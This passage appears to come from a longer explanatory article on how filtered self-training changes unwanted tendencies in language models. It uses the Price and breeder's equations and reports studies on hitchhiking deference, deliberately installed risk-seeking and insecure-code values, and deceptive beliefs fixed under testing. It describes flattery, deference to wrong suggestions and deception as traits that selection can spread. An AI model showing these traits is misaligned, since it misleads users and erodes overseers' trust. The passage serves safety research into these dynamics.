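| Strong | 0.46% | 0.09 points | 0.3–0.7% |
| Weak | 2.74% | 0.45 points | 1.9–3.7% |
| Random | 2.98% | 0.49 points | 2.1–4.0% |

Without selection, retraining adds almost one point over ten rounds. The weak filter reduces this increase by 0.24 points, about half the typical noise. If the 10,000 outputs are only as informative as 4,000 independent ones, the noise under the weak filter rises to about 0.7 points.

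If a developer ran one lineage with the weak filter and one with random rejection, the filtered lineage would end up with a higher share of the tendency more than a third of the time. The developer would need about 60 lineages of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could instead measure the filter directly, but an 80% chance of telling a *d* of 6% from an *f* of 5% requires about 4,400 outputs known to show the tendency. If 2% of outputs show it, the developer would have to generate about 220,000 outputs to get that many.

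The developer also has to estimate the final share from a sample. Testing 500 outputs would add an error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is more than ten rounds of drift would add. Even with perfect measurement, about one run in 20 under the weak filter would end below 2% and look like a modest success, although the share is expected to rise.

For a run this short, reducing *u* may help more than slightly improving the filter. If *u* were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the weak filter's expected result would be about 1.9%. Even without that reduction, a single run would usually be enough to identify the strong filter, because its range doesn't overlap with the other two.

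### Traits that come in degrees

So far, we have treated the tendency as either present or absent in an output. But a tendency such as flattery can also vary in degree, and a filter might shift its average level without eliminating it. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, covers both all-or-nothing and graded tendencies.

Give each output a trait score *z* and a relative fitness *w*, its weight in the training set divided by the average weight. Let Δ*z* be the difference between an output's score and the score of what the next model produces in its place. Then

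change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if outputs with higher scores tend to get more weight. The other term is the transmission term.

In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) derives the equation from definitions alone. The new average is the average of *w*(*z* + Δ*z*). Subtracting the old average leaves the average of *wz* minus the average of *z*, plus the average of *w*Δ*z*. Since *w* averages 1, the difference between the first two terms is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

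Suppose a model writes six answers whose flattery scores are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, with an average of 4. A judge keeps the answers that scored 5 and 7. Each kept answer has a *w* of 3, and the others have a *w* of 0. The kept answers average 6, so the selection term is +2. If the next model's answers score one point lower on average than the ones it learned from, the transmission term is −1, and average flattery rises from 4 to 5.

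For a yes-or-no tendency, *z* is 1 or 0, and the selection term becomes −*sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *sp*). The transmission term becomes *u*(1 − *p*′) − *vp*′, the net effect of reintroduction and loss. Chance affects *w* because some outputs enter the training set by luck. Gardner notes that using each individual's expected fitness instead of its actual success removes the effect of chance.

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler rule, the breeder's equation:

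*R* = *h*²*S*

*An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* studies the same two quantities, the selection differential *S* and the response *R*. *S* is the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole generation, and *R* is the resulting change in the offspring. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* explains that the heritability, *h*², is the fraction of *S* that reaches the next generation. According to *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, *S* is the covariance term in Price's equation.

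In the flattery example, *S* is 2 and *R* is 1, which suggests a heritability of 0.5, meaning that the model learns half of any change the judge makes. But *R* would also be 1 if retraining removed one point of flattery whatever the judge did. If the judge chose at random, average flattery would stay at 4 in the first case and fall to 3 in the second. The breeder's equation describes only the first case, so a developer who wants to use it should include some rounds with random selection.

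### An accounting rule applied to reinforcement learning

The Price equation can't forecast anything by itself, and some critics have called it empty for that reason. Gardner agrees that prediction needs a model with further assumptions, but he defends the equation as a general definition of selection.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use it to track traits that a reward doesn't mention. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. They then measured how much a wrong suggestion changed the model's choice.

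When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the effect at the end of training was near zero. Deference spread because it often produced the right answer, not because the reward favoured it directly.

The covariance, summed over 100 updates, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. This is good evidence that the researchers estimated its terms accurately, but not that anyone could have predicted the outcome. Calculating their *w* requires the updated model, because *w* is an output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting.

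Their selection term also covers more than filtering. In their version, an output's trait score never changes, so the transmission term is zero and every change in the model's output probabilities counts as selection. The covariance would then include any reintroduction of the trait through retraining. A positive covariance shows that the update raised the average trait score, but not that the reward favoured the trait.

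Another experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model through 20 updates. Features that initially correlated with high reward generally became more active, and those that correlated with low reward became less active. Most of the change occurred by the third to fifth update, while accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation predicted the direction of change fairly well but its size poorly. A forecast needs an extra assumption about how the covariance changes from one update to the next.

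### An experiment on value dynamics

The simplest such assumption is that the first round's conditions persist. An experiment called "value dynamics", described in a July 2026 forum post, tested this assumption in a filtered self-training loop. The experimenter fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have one of two values, either risk-seeking or a tendency to generate insecure code.

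In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates it preferred. The model then trained on the kept answers, and the value was measured again on separate prompts. The runs differed in the judge and in the sources of the candidates and alternatives.

For the risk-seeking models, the measured value was the share of answers that chose the risky gamble. For the insecure-code models, it was based on answers to three fixed questions about the model's own coding habits, which a frozen copy of the original model scored from 0 to 1 for insecurity. This score measures the model's descriptions of its code, which could change even if the code it wrote did not.

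The first prediction was that the next model's value would equal the average value of the kept answers. In the breeder's terms, this assumes a heritability of 1. Across 340 rounds, the prediction was off by 0.081 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.128 for a prediction of no change. The retrained model's value was therefore roughly that of the answers the judge had kept, but the errors were large enough to matter.

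The second prediction concerned what the judge would keep, and used two quantities:

- spread, the standard deviation of the value among the candidates for a prompt
- agreement, the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value

Multiplying them predicts how far the kept average will lie from the average of all six candidates. This follows from Price's covariance, which is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. A complete formula would also multiply by the intensity of selection, which depends on the fraction kept. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best two of six gives an intensity of about 0.95, so leaving it out makes little difference. Keeping the best one of 100 gives an intensity of about 2.5, and the shorter formula would greatly underestimate the difference between the averages.

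Across 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the effect of selection (*R*² = 0.80). Spread and agreement came from the same candidates and judge scores that produced this effect, so the prediction is close to an identity, and the high *R*² is mainly evidence that the shortcut works.

A harder test used only measurements from the first round. The experimenter held spread and agreement at their initial values, applied the rule repeatedly, and compared the forecast with each run's final value. The average error was 0.118, against 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecast's error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. But assuming no change was a weak baseline because the values moved so far, mostly in the first rounds. A fairer baseline would be a forecast that every value moves to whichever extreme the judge prefers.

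The experimenter then added random error to the model in three places. The measured value has sampling error, the effect of the judge's choices differs somewhat from spread times agreement, and training brings the value only close to the kept average. The experimenter estimated the sizes of these errors from the gaps between the earlier predictions and the results.

| | Simulated runs | Real runs |
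|---|---|---|
| Total round-to-round change | 0.709 | 0.648 |
| Changes of direction per run | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Standard deviation of final values | 0.387 | 0.370 |

The forecast also gave each run a band meant to contain its final value 80% of the time. The bands contained 89% of the final values, so they were probably somewhat too wide, which is better for a safety forecast than being too narrow. Still, the experimenter had set the noise using errors from these experiments, so a new set of runs would be a stronger test.

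Two interventions, each tested in a single experiment, had the effects expected from the formula. In one run, the candidates had become so alike that the judge had almost nothing to choose between. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In another run, a risk-seeking value had risen near the top of the scale. The experimenter replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer, which set agreement to −1, and the value fell.

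Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run, as training altered the candidates given to the judge. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, agreement rose in some and fell in others. A forecast that held agreement at its starting value couldn't have predicted this split. Eicher (2026) reports a similar unpredictability in simulated populations of models that evolve under testing. Even when test accuracy correlated with true value at 0.8, the deceptive beliefs that became fixed varied.

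The experiment was a five-week project with two small models, short loops and values that the experimenter had installed deliberately. These conditions make selection easy to see. Measured the same way, agreement with the unwanted tendency in the running example is only about −0.15 for the strong filter and about −0.006 for the weak one. The spread is also small, at 0.14 for a tendency that appears in 2% of outputs, compared with 0.5 for one that appears in half. A forecast with an average error of 12 points on a 100-point scale is accurate enough to show where a strong value is heading under a partisan judge, but not whether a tendency in 2% of outputs will fall to 0.5% or rise to 3%.
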